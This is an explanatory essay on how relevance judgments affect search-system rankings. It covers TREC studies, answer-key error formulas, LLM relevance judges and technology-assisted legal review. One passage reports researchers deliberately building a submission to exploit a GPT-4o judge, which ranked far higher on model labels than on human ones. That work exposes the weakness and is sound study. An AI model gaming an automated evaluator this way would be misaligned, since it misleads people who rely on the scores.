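The Deep Learning collection was a harder test of stability than TREC-4 because it has bare queries, four grades and lower agreement. Parry and colleagues drew 10,000 mixed keys from the NIST judgments and those of their new annotators, ranked the systems by nDCG@10 under each key, and compared these rankings with the official one. The mean tau was 0.897, and it was 0.879 across combinations of the new annotators alone. About 5% and 6% of pairs changed order, respectively, so the overall ranking was again quite stable.

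The exception was a group of newer systems, which changed rank the most, while many older systems based on matching words hardly moved. Some of the newer systems use a large language model to reorder the results of a simpler search. Others are smaller models trained to imitate the rankings of a larger one (distillation). Some pairs of a large language model and another neural ranker swapped places often even when their scores were far apart, which the simple model above would not predict.

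The changes went in both directions. Rankers based on GPT-4o fell significantly when they reordered results from BM25, a standard word-matching method, but were steadier when they reordered results from a neural system. RankZephyr, a model distilled from larger language models, often rose.

Parry and colleagues had suspected that years of development on the same collection might fit systems to the opinions of its original assessors. A fall under new judgments is consistent with that, but they think the most likely cause of GPT-4o's instability is its sensitivity to the order in which it receives the documents. RankZephyr was trained to be less sensitive to this order. The experiment shows that the ranks of such systems depend unusually strongly on the judgments used, but it does not establish why.

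### Close contests at the top

Two rankings can have a high tau and still order the best systems differently, because tau gives every pair of systems equal weight. Search researchers often treat rankings with a tau of 0.9 or more as equivalent. Yilmaz and colleagues demonstrate the problem with TREC-8 systems scored using far fewer judgments than usual. They pooled only the first document, or the first six, from each system's list and compared the resulting rankings with the official one.

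| Documents pooled from each list | Tau, all systems | Tau, ten best | Tau, ten worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.733 | −0.378 | 0.955 |
| 6 | 0.898 | 0.156 | 0.909 |

In the second row, tau for all systems is almost the same as in the 2025 replication, but the order of the ten best systems is barely related to their official order. An overall tau near 0.9 therefore can't rule out large changes at the top of the ranking. The table doesn't show that the replication had such changes, because those in the second row came from a shortage of judgments rather than a change of assessor.

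Yilmaz and colleagues propose a measure called AP correlation, which gives more weight to the top of the list. For each system below first place, it takes the share of the systems ranked above it that belong there, and then averages these shares:

AP correlation = 2/(*N* − 1) × Σ *C*(*i*)/(*i* − 1) − 1

*N* is the number of systems, *C*(*i*) is the number correctly placed above the system at rank *i*, and the sum runs from rank 2 to rank *N*. In one of the paper's examples, the true order of eight systems is 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8. One method ranks them 4 3 1 2 5 6 7 8 and another ranks them 1 2 3 4 8 7 5 6. Tau is 0.64 for both, but AP correlation is 0.24 for the first method and 0.77 for the second.

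A change of assessors can change the order of closely matched leaders, as it did in a contest at TREC 2016. Entrants had to find as many relevant documents as possible on 34 topics while submitting few others. In *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review*, Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest (2017) compared an automatic baseline with two efforts that involved people. They measured recall after each had submitted as many documents as the topic had relevant ones. On the official judgments, the baseline scored 0.71, a group called eDiscoveryTeam 0.67, and a third entry 0.51. On the majority vote of three other assessors, who judged a sample, the baseline scored 0.63, eDiscoveryTeam 0.67, and the third entry 0.51. The top two changed places, but the gap between them was not statistically significant on either set of judgments.

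eDiscoveryTeam had also disputed the official judgments and produced its own "corrected" key, whose overlap with the official one was 0.75. For this comparison, Grossman and colleagues adjusted recall to allow for documents that the team had reviewed in advance. The baseline then led by 0.79 to 0.67 on the official key, but only by 0.74 to 0.73 on the team's.

The baseline learns from relevance judgments as it searches, and in both of those comparisons it had learned from the official ones. When Grossman and colleagues let it learn from the team's key and scored it on that key, it reached 0.79 again, regaining the 0.05 it had lost when its training and test labels came from different people. They conclude that a reliable comparison doesn't require precise judgments, and the order was never significantly reversed. But they had coordinated the track themselves, and the size of the baseline's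 lead depended heavily on the key.

### Careless and over-generous assessors

Voorhees's assessors were experienced and conscientious. *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation* (Carterette and Soboroff, 2010) examines what happens when some assessors make large, systematic errors, as paid online workers might. It studies TREC's Million Query track, which collected fewer judgments per topic and used many more topics. Averages held up well, but the errors could have a large effect on the ranking of systems.

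The effect of assessor errors on a ranking depends on their direction. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* reports that in Carterette and Soboroff's simulations, "liberal" assessors, who accept documents too readily, disrupted the ranking, while "conservative" assessors, who are slow to accept a document, left it stable.

Suppose a pool has 1,000 documents, of which 50 are relevant. A conservative assessor who misses half of the relevant documents produces an answer key of 25 documents, all relevant. A liberal assessor who finds all 50 but also accepts 10% of the others adds 95 false positives, so about two thirds of the answer key is wrong. Systems then earn most of their credit for retrieving irrelevant documents.

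*Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track* (Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2009) describes an assessor who marked 64% of a batch of 501 documents as responsive to a request about prepay transactions. The average in the other batches was 9%, although the track had divided the documents among batches at random. Many of the accepted documents had nothing to do with prepay transactions but might have suited another request, such as the one on football. Hedin and colleagues suspect that the assessor was looking for documents relevant to any of the seven requests. They discarded the whole batch.

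### Rare targets

Even a careful assessor can produce a badly distorted key if relevant documents are rare. Suppose a collection has 3,000 relevant documents and 700,000 others. An assessor reads all of them, catches 70% of the relevant ones and wrongly accepts only 0.5% of the rest. The key then marks 5,600 documents as relevant, of which 2,100 are true positives and 3,500 are false positives.

A perfect system returns exactly the 3,000 relevant documents, of which 2,100 are among the 5,600 listed as relevant in the key. Its measured precision is 2,100/3,000 = 70%, and its measured recall is 2,100/5,600 = 37.5%, even though it found every relevant document.

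If there are *R* relevant and *N* non-relevant documents, and the assessor catches a share *c* of the former and accepts a share *f* of the latter, a perfect system gets

measured precision = *c*

measured recall = *cR*/(*cR* + *fN*)

The perfect system's measured precision depends only on the share of relevant documents the assessor catches, but its measured recall also depends on how rare relevant documents are. If 70,000 of the same 703,000 documents had been relevant, the same assessor would have produced 49,000 true positives and about 3,200 false ones, and the system's measured recall would have been 94%.

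Whether an assessor's mistakes change the ranking of systems depends on which of those mistakes the systems share. A system that returns only a random half of the relevant documents would score 70% precision and about 19% recall, and would still rank below the perfect system. But a system that returns only 1,500 of the key's true positives and 1,500 of its false positives would score 100% precision and 54% recall, and would rank above the perfect system even though its real precision and recall are both 50%.

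The 2009 Legal Track produced a distortion of this kind on three requests. Hedin and colleagues compared each submission with the first-pass codes on the sampled documents. For the best submissions, the overlap was only 0.31 on prepay transactions, 0.19 on financial forecasts and 0.19 on the destruction of documents. Their teams appealed most of these disagreements, and the senior lawyers upheld at least 85% of the appeals. Measured against the corrected key, the same submissions had an estimated recall of 0.78, 0.87 and 0.76. On the football request, where relevant messages were more common, the two best submissions already had an overlap of about 0.8 with the first-pass codes.

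The low initial overlap has two possible explanations. The first-pass assessors may have been biased, for instance by consistently reading the requests too broadly. Or they may have made mistakes at an ordinary rate, but still enough of them to outnumber the few relevant documents.

Ordinary mistakes alone could have sharply lowered a good submission's recall on the request about prepay transactions. After the appeals, Hedin and colleagues estimated that 1,524 of the collection's 569,034 messages were relevant, or 0.3%. The best submission, from the University of Waterloo, had found about 1,190 of them. With the error rates from the example above, a first-pass key would have contained about 1,070 true positives and 2,840 false ones. Waterloo would have been credited with about 830 messages, for a recall of 21%. If the assessors had wrongly accepted 1% of the non-relevant messages instead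 of 0.5%, its recall would have been 12%.

Those error rates are not extreme. Grossman and Cormack's counts for all seven requests imply that the first-pass reviewers caught about 78% of the documents in the final key and wrongly accepted about 3.7% of the others. The 3.7% figure probably overstates the rate in the full collection, because disputed documents were overrepresented in the reviewed sample. Bias may also have contributed, since the discarded batch shows that at least one assessor badly misunderstood the assignment.

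Sampling magnified the effect of individual mistakes. The assessors on the prepay request reviewed only 1,927 of the 562,971 messages that no team had submitted, so each represented about 290 messages. Six false positives in that sample would have more than doubled the estimated number of relevant messages, adding over 1,700. *Assessor error in stratified evaluation* (Webber, Oard and colleagues, 2010) examines assessor error in evaluations like this one, which sample different parts of a collection at different rates.

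The teams hardly used appeals on the request about financial analysts, so it serves as a comparison. One team made none, and the other contested only a small part of its disagreements with the first-pass codes. The highest recall was 0.08. Hedin and colleagues consider these results unreliable and describe them as still essentially scores from before adjudication.

The corrected scores also depended on who appealed. Across submissions, the share of disagreements a team appealed correlated strongly with how much its score improved (r = 0.86). Hedin and colleagues note that this may be partly because teams that understood the senior lawyer's standard were better at both finding documents and spotting errors in the key.

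The final recall of about 80% was also measured against imperfect relevance judgments. A team had little reason to appeal when a reviewer rejected a relevant document that the team had also missed. Any such documents are missing from the final count of relevant ones, which makes the teams' recall look higher than it was.

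## Why an answer key under-scores a system better than itself

In the example with 3,000 relevant documents, a perfect system scored 70% precision and 37.5% recall because the assessor made mistakes. Soboroff argues that every answer key has this effect. A system better than the key can't get full marks, and its score looks like that of a system worse than the key. Soboroff is right about the score, but the better system won't necessarily rank below a worse one.

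### The ideal-ranking argument

Soboroff treats the key as a function *R* that maps each search need to its relevant documents. Under a measure such as average precision, the highest possible score goes to the "ideal ranking", which puts every document that is relevant under *R* ahead of all the others.

No other list can beat the ideal ranking, though one can tie with it. Suppose another list contains a relevant document that the ideal ranking lacks. If *R* includes that document, the first ranking wasn't actually ideal. If *R* doesn't include it, the measure treats it as irrelevant, so the other list gains nothing from it.

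A system that improves on the answer key scores lower than a copy of the key. Suppose the key for a topic lists four relevant documents and the assessor overlooked a fifth. If a system returns the fifth document first and the other four after it, everything it returned is relevant, but its average precision is (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4 + 4/5)/4 = 0.68, compared with 1 for a copy of the key.

Soboroff concludes that the "super-human" results reported on some benchmarks are measurement error, because a system that performs better than a human must make decisions that differ from those in the key.

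He allows for cases in which the people compared with the system did not write the key. For example, a language model can outscore most people on a standardized test, and the comparison is meaningful because the test takers didn't supply the answers. In search evaluations, the only person available for comparison is usually the assessor whose judgments make up the key.

A model can also produce a useful answer key if it has information that the systems being scored lack. In a 2007 study that Soboroff cites, Büttcher and colleagues trained a classifier on some of the human judgments for a set of topics and used it to label more documents for the same topics. The search systems had not seen those judgments, so the classifier's labels could still measure the systems' performance. This advantage may not last, since a later system could be better than the classifier even without those judgments,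 or could have TREC's judgments in its training data.

### What a wrong key does to scores and to order

The theorem fixes the top score but does not determine the order of the systems below it. For yes-or-no items, a simple calculation gives that order. Let *a* be a model's true accuracy, *g* the share of items that the key has wrong, and *r* the model's error rate on those items.

On the items that the key has wrong, the model gives right answers to a share *g*(1 − *r*) of the whole test and gets no credit for them. Its other right answers, *a* − *g*(1 − *r*), match the key and earn credit. The model also earns credit for repeating the key's mistakes. With only two possible labels, any error on an item that the key has wrong must be the same error, so this adds *gr*. The total is

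measured accuracy = *a* − *g*(1 − *r*) + *gr* = *a* − *g* + 2*gr*

The table applies the formula to a key with 10% wrong labels (*g* = 0.10).

| Model | True accuracy | Error rate where the key is wrong | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Errors independent of the key's | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| Errors independent of the key's | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Repeats half of the key's errors | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
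| Makes exactly the key's errors | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If a model's errors are independent of the key's, its error rate is the same everywhere, so *r* = 1 − *a* and the formula becomes

measured accuracy = *g* + *a*(1 − 2*g*)

As long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, the more accurate model still gets the higher score, but the wrong labels shrink the gap between models. When 10% of the labels are wrong (*g* = 0.10), a true difference of 5 points shows up as 4, so it takes more test items to detect.

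Soboroff predicts that if a language model writes the answer key, the next, better model will score lower than the old one. This is true if the old model wrote the key, because it then scores 1 by construction, but the better model may still score higher than other systems.

Shared errors can still reverse the order, as they did in the example with 3,000 relevant documents. The less accurate of two models gets the higher score whenever 2*g* times the difference in their *r* values exceeds the difference in their true accuracy. In the table, the 90% model that repeats half of the key's errors ties with the perfect model. It would tie with the 95% model if it repeated only 30% of them. A student trained on labels from the same source as the key could easily repeat that many, and the distortion would carry over to PGR.

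With more than two possible labels, a model and the key can both mislabel an item and still disagree, so the model gets less credit for items they both get wrong than the formula suggests. The formula also assumes that each item has a true label. When a bare query has two legitimate readings, *g* depends on whose reading is treated as correct.

### How people score against each other's keys

Researchers can measure how far disagreement alone lowers a score by scoring one assessor's judgments against another's, as if the first assessor were a search system. In the best-known result, from Voorhees, assessors scored about 65% precision at 65% recall. Search researchers have treated this as a practical upper bound for systems, reasoning that a machine is unlikely to agree with an assessor more than a second assessor does.

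A system could exceed this bound, unlike the limit in Soboroff's theorem. It might learn one assessor's standard from examples and then match that assessor better than a colleague would. Later experiments on document review have challenged the bound.

Parry and colleagues ran a similar test on the 2019 Deep Learning collection. They ranked passages by their new annotators' grades, highest first, and scored these rankings against the original NIST judgments. Each topic had two annotators, and nDCG@10 was 0.76 when passages were ranked by the lower of the two grades, 0.79 by the higher, and 0.81 by the average.

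The leading rankers reach 0.78 to 0.80, and the confidence intervals are too wide to separate them from the annotators. Parry and colleagues therefore propose about 0.81 as a realistic upper bound and suspect that any system above it may have overfitted to the original labels. They knew of no system that had reported such a score.

A higher score could come from overfitting, or from a system being better than the annotators at guessing what the NIST assessors took a short query to mean. Either would raise agreement with the key, so nDCG@10 alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

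The systems match the annotators only near the top of the list. When Parry and colleagues restricted all the rankings to the regraded passages, the annotators' rankings had 75% to 86% of the relevant passages in the first 100, while those of the four systems in the comparison had 65% to 69%.

### Results that people prefer to the labeled answer

A person who scores 0.81 on someone else's key might have the better judgment on the disputed passages. Someone has to look at those passages again to find out. Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues did this for MS MARCO, a large Microsoft collection of Bing queries and web passages, in *Shallow pooling for sparse labels* (2021).

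Of the 6,980 queries in MS MARCO's development set, 94% have a single passage labeled as relevant. The original assessors saw ten candidate passages for each query and picked one that contained an answer. Nothing indicates that they were asked to pick the best one. The public leaderboard nevertheless treats the labeled passage as the right answer. It uses mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which gives a system 1 for a query if the labeled passage comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, and averages these scores over all queries.

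Arabzadeh and colleagues had noticed that their ranker's first choice often looked better than the labeled passage. In an experiment, they showed paid online workers two passages side by side and asked which one best answered the question. The ranker stood only 30th on the leaderboard at the time.

The ranker put the labeled passage first for 1,868 queries. For the other 5,112, workers preferred the ranker's first choice to the labeled passage 58.6% of the time. The workers' choices were noisy but not random, since when the ranker and the label agreed on a passage, workers preferred it to the ranker's second choice 65.7% of the time. Arabzadeh and colleagues call the ranker "better than perfect" because a system that always returned the labeled passage first would have a perfect MRR of 1 but lose this comparison.

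Two of the paper's examples show that a preferred passage isn't always a correction. For "what are the steps to a waltz dance", the labeled passage refers to a diagram the reader can't see and gives only the leader's steps. The ranker's passage explains the basic box step without needing a picture, which seems better. For "what is ladder move", the labeled passage is about climbing the career ladder, while the ranker's describes an instruction in ladder logic, a language for programming industrial controllers. The worker chose the ranker's passage, but only the searcher knows which meaning was intended.

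Arabzadeh and colleagues then made a new answer key for 500 queries. For each query, they pooled the labeled passage with the top-ranked passages from leading systems, had workers compare every pair, and took the passage with the most wins as the new right answer. A system that perfectly reproduced the old labels would have an MRR of 0.33 on this key, which is lower than the scores of 12 of the 16 real systems.

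That comparison is somewhat unfair to the old labels, because the copy gets either 1 or 0 on each query, while a real system gets partial credit for ranking the new answer second or third. Comparing only first choices removes this advantage, and three systems still beat the old labels by a statistically significant margin.

The new key also changed the order of the systems. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.65, so about 21 of the 120 pairs were reversed. The system with the highest score on the old labels fell to seventh, and the new leader had been third. The top ten had all scored between 0.34 and 0.40 on the old labels, so small changes in score could reorder them. Even so, people use a leaderboard to find the best system, and this one may have put the wrong system first.

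### When a language model writes the key

Soboroff mainly criticizes the use of language models to produce relevance judgments. A model that labels documents for relevance does the same job as a system that ranks them by relevance. If one model does both, then *r* = 1 and the system gets full marks no matter how many labels are wrong.

*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) had already warned of this circularity. It added that systems based on quite different principles, such as word matching, might be at a disadvantage because they estimate relevance differently from the judge.

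Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, tested the danger with a TREC 2024 submission designed to exploit a model judge. They collected the top 20 passages from each of 15 preliminary rankings, had GPT-4o grade them and compare the best ones in pairs, and submitted the resulting order. The submission ranked fifth when the answer key came from UMBRELA, the GPT-4o judging method from the Thai flag example, and 28th when the key came from human assessors.

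Clarke and Dietz also simulated what would happen if every team used the judge as a component. They reordered all the submissions by UMBRELA's labels, then scored them with both those labels and human judgments. The reordering generally improved scores on human judgments, so the labels contained useful information. But they no longer worked for measuring the result. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 on UMBRELA's labels but between 0.68 and 0.72 on human judgments. Among the top five, tau between the two rankings was −0.40, so seven of the ten pairs were in opposite orders.

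Even without this reordering, the judge's rankings were least reliable at the top. Tau between UMBRELA's ranking and the human one was 0.89 over all 75 submissions but 0.51 among the best 20, where about 24% of pairs were reversed. Some of this drop would occur with any two answer keys, because closely matched systems change places easily. Clarke and Dietz could not measure how much, because they had no second set of human judgments. They had human judgments for only 27 queries, and they acknowledge that some of the differences could be noise.

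*Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Otero, Parapar and Barreiro, 2025) compared system rankings based on human and GPT-4 labels across five years of Deep Learning collections. When systems were scored by nDCG, tau between the two rankings was 0.80 to 0.90, and the top-weighted AP correlation was slightly lower, at 0.77 to 0.85. The difference was larger when systems were scored by average precision, with tau at 0.62 to 0.85 and the top-weighted AP correlation at 0.49 to 0.72. Some systems moved by more than 40 places between the two rankings.

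Otero and colleagues also looked at pairs of systems that did not differ significantly under human judgments. With nDCG and equal numbers of topics, 36% to 67% of these pairs differed significantly under GPT-4's labels. They call these false positives, which is a little strong, because the human and model labels covered different topics, and finding no significant difference with human labels doesn't prove that there is none.

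### Inflated grades and favored systems

Language models often give higher grades than people do. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open models regrade passages from the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning collections. On the four-grade scale, the models graded 45% to 67% of passages higher than the NIST assessors had, and only 5% to 12% lower. The models behaved like the "liberal" assessors who disrupted system rankings in Carterette and Soboroff's simulations.

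A higher grade may be correct, but Yu and colleagues also found inconsistencies that don't depend on the human labels. They asked the models which of two passages was better, then asked again with the passages in the opposite order. The answer changed in 24% to 45% of cases, and in each of those cases at least one of the two answers must be wrong. Shortening a passage also tended to lower its grade, even when another model had checked that the meaning was the same.

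Language models don't always inflate relevance grades. Thomas and colleagues had a version of GPT-4 regrade 3,000 documents from a 2004 TREC collection. With one of their best prompts, the model was stricter than the assessors, labeling 44% of the documents not relevant against the assessors' 33%. When it labeled a document relevant, the assessors agreed 94% of the time.

In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) tested whether language-model judges favor systems that use language models. They built "oracle" rankings by sorting BM25's top 100 passages according to the human labels, and made worse versions by swapping good and bad results. They then scored both kinds of oracle ranking and a set of language-model rankers, first with the human key and then with keys from Google's Gemini models. The table shows nDCG@10 on the 2019 collection.

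| Ranking | Human key | Gemini 1.5 Pro key |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted by human labels | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Ranker using Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| BM25 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

With Gemini's labels as the answer key, every ranker based on a language model scored higher than the ranking sorted by human labels. Balog and colleagues call this a clear and substantial bias. The judge did not seem to favor AI-written prose, since the score of the human-sorted ranking barely changed when they replaced the passages with versions rewritten by Gemini.

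The reversal could also have occurred because the model judge was right where the assessors were wrong. Balog and colleagues treat the human labels as the truth, and the oracle rankings are copies of those labels. By Soboroff's theorem, a copy is guaranteed to score best only on the key it came from. A model judge that corrected the assessors' errors would also mark the copy down, and would favor rankers that had got the same passages right. The reversal therefore doesn't show whether the judge and the rankers share errors or correct answers. Finding out would take judgments from someone who supplied neither key.

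### Evidence in favor of model judges

Thomas and colleagues had gold labels at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, from searchers who rated results for their own searches at or close to the time they needed them. The searchers included employees, contractors and members of the public. Their ratings gave about 2.5 million pairs of a better and a worse result, in about ten languages. Thomas and colleagues then checked how often each group of labelers agreed with the searcher about which result in a pair was better.

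| Labeler | Accuracy relative to typical crowd workers |
|---|---|
| Best crowd workers | +19% |
| Microsoft employees | +24% |
| GPT-4 | +28% |

The comparison fits Soboroff's first exception because neither GPT-4 nor the people it outperformed had written the key, so it is much better evidence that a model can exceed human labelers than high agreement with those labelers would be. Trained assessors at Bing also relabeled a sample of the model's labels every week. Large shifts in disagreement were rare, and when investigators looked into them, they sided with the model as often as with the assessors. When Bing retrained parts of its ranker on the model's labels, relevance improved by about as much as it normally did in six months.

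Bing had chosen GPT-4's prompt for its agreement with searchers' labels, which may have made the model look better than it is. On the TREC documents, kappa between GPT-4 and the assessors ranged from 0.20 to 0.64 across 32 prompts, and from 0.50 to 0.72 across paraphrases of a single prompt. Thomas and colleagues tested whether a prompt chosen on half of the documents would still beat their baseline on the other half, and it did in all 1,000 random splits. The selection is therefore unlikely to have been pure luck, but the exact size of GPT-4's lead over the employees remains uncertain. Thomas and colleagues also warn that systems tuned to a model's labels could come to fit its quirks, though they saw no sign of this at Bing.

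In a newer study of a legal collection, *NORMASTCU*, Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (2026) had four auditors at Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts judge search results for 46 queries, and averaged their grades to make a reference key. Three language models, each with two prompts, graded the same documents. On average, the models' grades were 0.08 to 0.52 points higher than the auditors' on a scale from 0 to 2.

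Despite this, the models often ranked 15 search systems much as the reference key did. With nDCG@10, tau was 0.81 to 0.92 for the models and 0.94, 0.92, 0.54 and 0.54 for the individual auditors. Every model therefore reproduced the combined human ranking better than two of the four auditors, even though the auditors' own grades were part of the average. But those two auditors had also left 87 and 99 of the 812 documents unjudged, which probably explains part of their low correlations. The models did less well on precision and recall in the first ten results, with tau between 0.77 and 0.87. Eight of the 15 systems were also variants of BM25, so the test covered fewer than 15 distinct approaches.

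Most of the models in these experiments are well behind current ones, and better judges should make fewer mistakes. By the formula, copying the key can put a model ahead of a rival only if the rival's true accuracy is less than 2*g* higher, so the harm from circularity also shrinks as *g* does. Evaluators still need to estimate *g*, and they can't do so from agreement between the judge and systems built on the same model.

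A compromise is to use people only where the model is unsure. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes a method that calibrates a model's scores on a few human judgments, accepts the labels the model is then confident in, and sends the rest to people. Yu and colleagues found that their models' raw confidence was nearly as high for wrong labels as for right ones, so without calibration many wrong labels would never reach a person.

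## Document-review systems that outperform the people who trained them

In a large lawsuit, lawyers may have to find the relevant documents among hundreds of thousands or millions. Many use technology-assisted review, in which people judge some of the documents and a classifier learns from their decisions to predict which others are relevant. In several experiments, such systems have exceeded the supposed upper bound of 65% precision at 65% recall, and one experiment tested directly whether a system can improve on the person whose labels it learned from.

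### Why a classifier can beat its labeler

Suppose 100 emails remind colleagues to pay their fantasy football dues, and all 100 are relevant to a request about football. A tired reviewer marks 30 not relevant. Nothing in the text sets these 30 apart from the other 70, so a classifier that uses only the text learns that such emails are usually relevant. It marks all 100 relevant, including the 30 that the reviewer got wrong.

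The classifier has no advantage over the reviewer who trained it when the reviewer's mistakes depend on what a document is about. If the reviewer thinks children's football falls outside the request, they will label every email about a child's game "not relevant", and the classifier will learn that rule along with the correct ones. Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2009) draw the same distinction in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*. Fatigue and wandering attention cause random variation, while a reviewer's stable goals and habits cause systematic variation, which an automated system can copy.

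A short formula makes the argument more exact. Take a group of documents that look alike to the classifier, and let *p* be the share of them that are truly relevant. If the reviewer catches a share *c* of relevant documents and wrongly accepts a share *f* of the others, regardless of content, then

share labeled relevant = *f* + (*c* − *f*)*p*

As long as *c* is larger than *f*, this share rises with *p*, so with enough examples the classifier will rank groups of documents in the same order as it would have with perfect labels. A fixed cutoff is less reliable. With *c* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.05, only 45.5% of the documents in a group that is 90% relevant are labeled "relevant". A classifier that accepts a document only if that label is more likely than not would reject the whole group.

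The number of examples needed depends on the reviewer's error rate. If a reviewer mislabels 30% of similar documents at random, the majority of 5 labels is wrong 16% of the time, and the majority of 25 labels about 2%. The classifier must also treat similar documents alike. One flexible enough to memorize every training label would repeat the reviewer's errors on the training documents.

Real reviewers make both kinds of mistakes. In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, Grossman and Cormack (2011) examined 211 documents from the 2009 Legal Track that professional reviewers had rejected but that a participating team and the senior lawyer had both accepted. They attributed 65% of these rejections to plain error, such as the rejection of an email whose writer planned to be shredding until 11 a.m. Another 31% came from misinterpreting the request,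 as when a reviewer rejected an automatic warning about a full mailbox, which the senior lawyer had counted as relevant to the destruction of documents. The remaining 4% were arguable. Plain errors may well average out, but a reviewer who misreads a guideline will probably misread it again, and a classifier could learn the misreading.

Reviewers can also develop systematic errors during the work. *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project* (Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) describes how experienced barristers trained a review system for a lawsuit in Ireland. As the system ran out of relevant documents, most reviewers accepted fewer and fewer, but some continued as before. In one review, one barrister was still marking 97% of documents relevant by the 39th batch, while two colleagues were down to 15% and 3%. Harbison and colleagues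 saw this several times, with different people and requests. A reviewer would come to associate certain words with relevance, usually incorrectly, and keep judging by them even with the briefing notes at hand. More training examples won't remove these errors, because they follow the wording of the documents.

### Separate labels for training and scoring

By Soboroff's theorem, no system can outscore its trainer on the trainer's own labels. Researchers therefore need to score the system against labels from a separate judgment to find out whether it has improved on its trainer.

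In their 2017 paper *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, Cormack and Grossman required the training and scoring labels in their experiments to be conditionally independent, meaning that, given a document's true relevance, an error in one set is no more or less likely when there is an error in the other. Earlier tests of their system had reported recall and precision of about 80%, but nearly all had used the same labels for training and scoring. Cormack and Grossman concede that those scores may have been "too good to be true".

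Separate labels also show how much worse a classifier does when its trainer has a different idea of relevance. In *Assessor disagreement and text classifier accuracy* (2013), William Webber and Jeremy Pickens trained classifiers on alternative assessors' labels and scored them by an authoritative assessor's labels. The classifiers' yes-or-no decisions were significantly worse than when the authoritative assessor also supplied the training labels. Their rankings suffered less, but a reader had to go 25% deeper on average to find the same number of relevant documents, for example through 1,250 documents instead of 1,000. The formula above predicts that a cutoff suffers more than a ranking, but it doesn't predict any lasting loss in the ranking. The extra 25% therefore probably reflects systematic differences between the assessors, or too few examples for random differences to average out.

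Practitioners have often worried more about inconsistency than about consistent error. The blog post *Less Is More* (e-Discovery Team, 2013) says that software trained on inconsistent coding gets mixed messages and may fail to find the right documents, which it calls "garbage in, garbage out". Inconsistency slows learning, but given enough examples, a classifier can recover more easily from a reviewer's random errors than from consistent ones.

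### Early comparisons of people and systems

Roitblat and colleagues studied a document review from Verizon's acquisition of MCI, in which 225 attorneys spent about four months reviewing 1.6 million items for the US Department of Justice, at a cost of $13.6 million. About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers judged a random sample of 5,000 of the documents again. Two commercial systems, C and D, classified the whole collection. The table compares both teams and both systems with the original review, which had marked a little under 10% of the documents responsive. The kappas are calculated from the study's counts.

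| | Marked responsive | Agreement with original review | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 24.2% | 75.6% | 0.16 |
| Team B | 28.8% | 72.0% | 0.15 |
| System C | 16.0% | 83.2% | 0.25 |
| System D | 16.9% | 83.6% | 0.29 |

Roitblat and colleagues suggest that the systems agreed more with the original review partly because they were consistent. If every reviewer is right 85% of the time and errs at random, two reviewers will agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of yes-or-no decisions, but a system that is always right will agree with either of them on 85%.

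One of the two systems learned partly from the judgments of Teams A and B, after a senior Verizon lawyer had settled their disagreements. These settled judgments matched the original review on 79.8% of the documents, and both systems matched it on more. So whichever system learned from them matched the original review better than its own training labels did. This would happen if errors in the labels averaged out during training, although the system also used other information.

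However, the original review was a weak answer key. When Grossman and Cormack scored the two human teams on the settled judgments instead, their F1 rose from 0.28 and 0.27 to 0.68 and 0.67. F1 combines precision and recall and is closer to the lower of the two. The new key favored the teams because it consisted of their own decisions. Still, changing the key raised their scores by much more than the gap between the teams and the systems, which had F1 scores of 0.34 and 0.38 on the original review. Grossman and Cormack call the comparison inconclusive.

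Grossman and Cormack's 2011 study compared two teams using technology-assisted review at the 2009 Legal Track with the first-pass human reviewers, scoring both groups against the final relevance judgments, after appeals. On average over five requests, the teams had 77% recall and 85% precision, and the reviewers had 59% and 32%. The difference in precision was highly significant, but the difference in recall was not. The teams read only 1.9% of the collection on average. On the football request, the reviewers did as well as the team that handled it.

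The study compared two groups of people, one of which had better tools. In that group, the company H5 used many precise queries, while a University of Waterloo team trained a classifier on its own members' judgments and had a person read every document it submitted. Neither team's system had learned from the first-pass reviewers, so the study doesn't show a system surpassing its trainers. It also covered only two of the track's eleven teams, and Cormack had belonged to one of them.

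### The TREC 4 simulation

Cormack and Grossman's 2017 study used the TREC-4 collection, which has 567,528 documents and 49 topics. The collection already had three sets of judgments, the official ones and those of the two alternate assessors from the Voorhees study. One alternate played the user who trains the system, the other settled disagreements, and the official judgments served as the answer key. The alternates then swapped roles, making 98 runs in total.

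1. The system ranks the documents for a topic and presents the most promising ones to the user.
2. The user marks each one relevant or not. The system learns from these decisions and ranks the remaining documents again.
3. The cycle continues until well past the "knee", the point at which further reading turns up far fewer relevant documents.

Cormack and Grossman then compared three ways of choosing the final set of documents. The first takes everything the system presented, and the second takes only what the user accepted. The third treats the system as having accepted every document before the knee and rejected every one after it, and the second assessor decides when the user and the system disagree.

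| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 | Documents judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person reads everything | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 567,528 |
| System alone | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 22,911 |
| System and user | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 22,911 |
| System, user and second assessor | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 23,662 |

The combination in the last row had higher recall and precision than a full manual review, with about 4% of the effort. Both differences were statistically significant (*p* = 0.0001 and 0.0002).

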